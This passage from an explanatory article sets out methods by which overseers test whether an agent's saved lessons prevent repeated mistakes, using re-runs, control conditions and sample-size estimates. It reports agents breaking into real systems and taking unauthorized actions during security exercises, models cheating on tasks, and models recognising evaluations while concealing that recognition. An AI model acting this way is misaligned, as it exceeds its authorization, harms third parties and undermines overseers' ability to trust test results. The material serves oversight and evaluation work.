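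A successful retry is also weak evidence, because agents often succeed the second time by chance. When Jayaram and colleagues ran the same DeepSeek agent twice with identical settings, about 32 of 168 tasks changed outcome, while the total number of successes barely changed. So roughly 16 tasks must have gone from failure to success, although the agent had learned nothing between runs.

### A test for one lesson

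Take the note that Claude saved in Meiklejohn's project, against pushing changes straight to the main branch. An overseer could test it as follows.

1. Define the mistake precisely enough that two people would agree on whether a run contains it. Fix the number of runs in advance.
2. Restore the situation just before the mistake, including the files, the conversation and any unfinished work. Use a copy of the project, where a bad push does no damage.
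3. Run the agent from that point many times in each of four conditions: with the lesson, with no lesson, with an irrelevant note of the same length, and with the lesson's content altered. The altered version could be "push small fixes straight to the main branch".
4. For each run, record whether the agent repeated the mistake and whether it completed the task.
5. Add new cases where the lesson should apply, such as a different project with the same review rule. Also add nearby cases where it shouldn't, such as a scratch project whose owner asks for a direct push.
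6. Repeat the test after the agent has done other tasks and updated its memory. Test an agent without the lesson at the same stage, in case the later test is simply harder.

Parts of this procedure already exist. BenchTrace restarts agents just before a known failure to measure their failure avoidance rate, and Nakayashiki compared lessons with irrelevant notes and with lessons from the opposite outcome.

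Anthropic used a similar method in a September 2026 assessment of incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during security exercises. The researchers re-ran each model from chosen points in the record, sometimes after editing the evidence it saw. One model had stopped its attack when it realized that the target was real, but it kept attacking in most of the re-runs, so stopping may have been luck. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. Overseers can therefore use re-runs to detect both false signs of improvement and real effects of added text.

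A run that starts just before the mistake can't show whether the lesson would have kept the agent out of the situation altogether, because the agent took its earlier steps without it. Some runs should therefore start at the beginning of the task. The overseer should also try inserting the lesson by hand and letting the memory system retrieve it. If the lesson works only when inserted by hand, the problem is retrieval.

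All four conditions need the same model and surrounding software. With memory, Jayaram and colleagues' agent scored about 9 points higher than one using Agentic Context Engineering. But the gap was already about 8 points when neither agent had memory, so the two memory systems added similar amounts to the scores.

It also helps to read some of the scored runs. In one WebArena task, the agent correctly answered that a user had spent $0.00, but the scoring program marked it wrong because the expected answer was "0". The agent then wrote a lesson about checking other accounts for missing orders.

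### What the results would mean

The table shows some possible patterns, with invented rates of recurrence.

| No lesson | Irrelevant note | Lesson | Altered lesson | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 10% | 70% | The agent follows the lesson, and its content prevents the mistake |
| 40% | 10% | 10% | 10% | Any note makes the agent more careful |
| 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% | A reminder of the subject helps, but the specific advice doesn't matter |
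| 40% | 40% | 40% | 70% | The agent follows notes, but this lesson adds nothing useful |
| 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | The agent ignores the note or can't carry it out |
| 40% | 40% | 60% | 20% | The lesson does harm, probably because its diagnosis is wrong |

Only the pattern in the top row is good evidence that this lesson corrected the mistake. The extra runs with the altered lesson are worth doing because they distinguish an agent that ignores its notes from one that follows them but would have avoided the mistake anyway.

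If the mistake becomes rarer but the agent completes no more tasks than before, it may have swapped one mistake for another, or it may be leaving work unfinished. For example, an agent could avoid pushing to the main branch by not pushing anything at all.

If the agent repeats the mistake less often in the original situation but not in new ones, the lesson is too narrow. If the agent starts refusing legitimate direct pushes, the lesson is too broad. If the improvement disappears after the agent works on other tasks, the overseer should check whether the lesson is still in memory, whether a later update changed it and whether the software still retrieves it.

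### How many runs it takes

Suppose the agent makes the mistake at a rate $p_1$ without the lesson and $p_2$ with it. The number of runs needed in each condition is approximately

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance, or power, of detecting a real difference. For a fall from 40% to 30%,

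$$n \approx \frac{7.84 \times (0.24 + 0.21)}{0.01} \approx 350$$

| Recurrence without the lesson | Recurrence with it | Runs per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | about 30 |
| 40% | 20% | about 80 |
| 40% | 30% | about 350 |
| 10% | 5% | about 430 |
| 1% | 0.5% | about 4,700 |

A few runs without the mistake are weak evidence that a lesson worked. An agent that makes a mistake 40% of the time will avoid it five times in a row with probability $0.6^5$, or about 8%. If a lesson lowered the rate to 30%, the probability would be $0.7^5$, or about 17%. Five clean runs therefore only about double the odds that the lesson had this effect rather than none.

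Hundreds of runs can still be affordable. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that one pass through WebArena's 812 tasks with GPT-5-mini cost about $25, or 3 cents per task. At that price, 350 runs in each of four conditions would cost about $43. Long coding sessions with a stronger model would cost far more, and an overseer with a small budget can detect only large effects.

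The runs should also cover several situations, because running one situation 350 times gives a precise answer about that situation but very little information about any other.

### Variation across runs and task orders

Even without any lessons, an agent's score varies from run to run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested every combination of three models, two sets of agent software and two settings, running each combination ten times on the 500 coding tasks of SWE-Bench Verified. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores varied even at temperature 0, where a model should always choose its most likely next word.

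In one task, two runs were identical for 93 tokens. Then the model wrote in one run that it would search for a piece of code, and in the other that it would check the source. It looked in different places in the two runs and fixed the bug in only one. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement typically takes nine full runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36.

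An agent that starts again from an empty memory will write different lessons, which can add another source of variation. To know whether a method of writing lessons works, a developer must repeat the learning as well as the test.

Ye and colleagues tested ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory, which saves step-by-step procedures from successful attempts. They ran each method three times on three sets of web tasks and gave it the true outcome of every attempt. On the tasks from GitLab, a site for managing code, the agent's best and worst runs differed by 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 points with ReasoningBank.

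Memory increased the variation in 17 of 24 comparisons, but three runs are too few to measure variation well. The pattern was also weaker with other models. ReasoningBank increased the variation in 7 of 12 comparisons with gpt-oss-120b, counting both task orders tested, and in 5 of 12 with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A lucky success can affect an agent's later behavior if the agent saves it as a lesson. WebArena's map site sometimes failed to load, so an agent estimated travel times from straight-line distances. This occasionally gave the right answer, and the agent saved the trick as a lesson. It went on to use the trick more often in runs where it had saved the lesson earlier.

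Ye and colleagues also changed the order of the tasks. The table shows average success rates over three runs.

| | No memory | Default order | Shuffled order 1 | Shuffled order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | 54.8% | 54.1% | 49.1% | 49.8% |
| WebArena, ReasoningBank | 54.8% | 56.3% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| VisualWebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | 54.9% | 54.5% | 52.4% | 52.9% |
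| VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank | 54.9% | 55.6% | 56.0% | 56.4% |

On WebArena, ReasoningBank's gain of 1.5 points became an average loss of about 4.5 points when the tasks came in a random order. The gain itself was still not statistically significant after six runs, when it was 1.4 points ($p = 0.07$).

The default order starts with easier tasks, which may let the agent build up sound lessons before it reaches hard ones. But ReasoningBank did slightly better on VisualWebArena when the tasks were shuffled, so a random order doesn't always hurt. All three task orders also share a single no-memory score. If earlier tasks leave posts or purchases on the websites, shuffling might have hurt an agent without memory too.

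The order of episodes can also change which method looks best. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), three methods learned from the same five episodes in three different orders, and a different method ranked first each time.

Gains can still be large enough to stand out from this noise. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports that memory improved performance on 86 new tasks in every learning run, by up to 17 points. Most published gains are smaller. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) found that the median advantage reported in nine papers on self-improving agents was 3.4 points. Detecting a gap of that size takes 5 to 23 independent learning runs per method, depending on the benchmark.

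### Mistakes that are too rare or costly to repeat

Some mistakes can't safely be repeated hundreds of times to test a lesson. The UK AI Security Institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times with real internet access. As TechSpot reported in August 2026, agents took unauthorized actions against real people and organizations in ten of those runs, or about 8%. Showing that a lesson had halved this rate would take about 550 runs with the lesson and another 550 without it, and many of the failures could harm someone.

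The usual alternative is to simulate the situation, which makes the mistake harmless and often much more common. In one of Anthropic's simulations, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models. If a lesson had an effect that large, around 20 runs with the lesson and 20 without would probably be enough to detect it. But such a simulation measures how the agent behaves once the dangerous situation has arisen, not how often the mistake happens in ordinary work.

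Old records can help an overseer tell whether a lesson has changed behavior. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged. It found no other incidents as serious as the four it already knew about. To judge a lesson, an overseer needs to know how many times the agent has faced the situation it covers since saving it. If the agent has avoided the mistake in all $n$ of those situations, the 95% upper limit on its mistake rate is roughly $3/n$, so after 300 clean cases the rate could still be 1%.

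When neither simulation nor old records can show whether the lesson changed behavior, the overseer should treat the lesson as untested and, if the mistake is serious, block the action in software.

### Agents that suspect a test

An agent may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment in which models could cheat on a task. Adding a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior lowered Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The older Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, falling from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single, fairly obvious trap, and peralice calls the results tentative.

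Other evidence is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models that mentioned being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. Suspicion of being tested could also make behavior worse. In Anthropic's simulations, the newer models took harmful actions only after saying that their surroundings were simulated.

Comparing four conditions partly controls for an agent's suspicion that it is being watched, since the agent may be equally suspicious in all of them. But if suspicion alone lowers the mistake rate to 7%, a lesson can't lower it much further. The lesson could also cause the suspicion, because a note about a past mistake suggests that someone is watching for it, while an irrelevant note doesn't. One remedy is to add a condition in which the note mentions the past mistake but gives no advice.

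Searching the transcript for signs that the agent suspects a test isn't enough, because an agent can recognize a test without saying so. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, an overview from a policy research group, cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

When a mistake is common and does little harm, an overseer can use the agent's ordinary tasks instead of an artificial test. The overseer withholds the lesson from a random half of the tasks and compares how often the mistake occurs in each half. Because the tasks are ordinary, the agent has no special reason to suspect a test.
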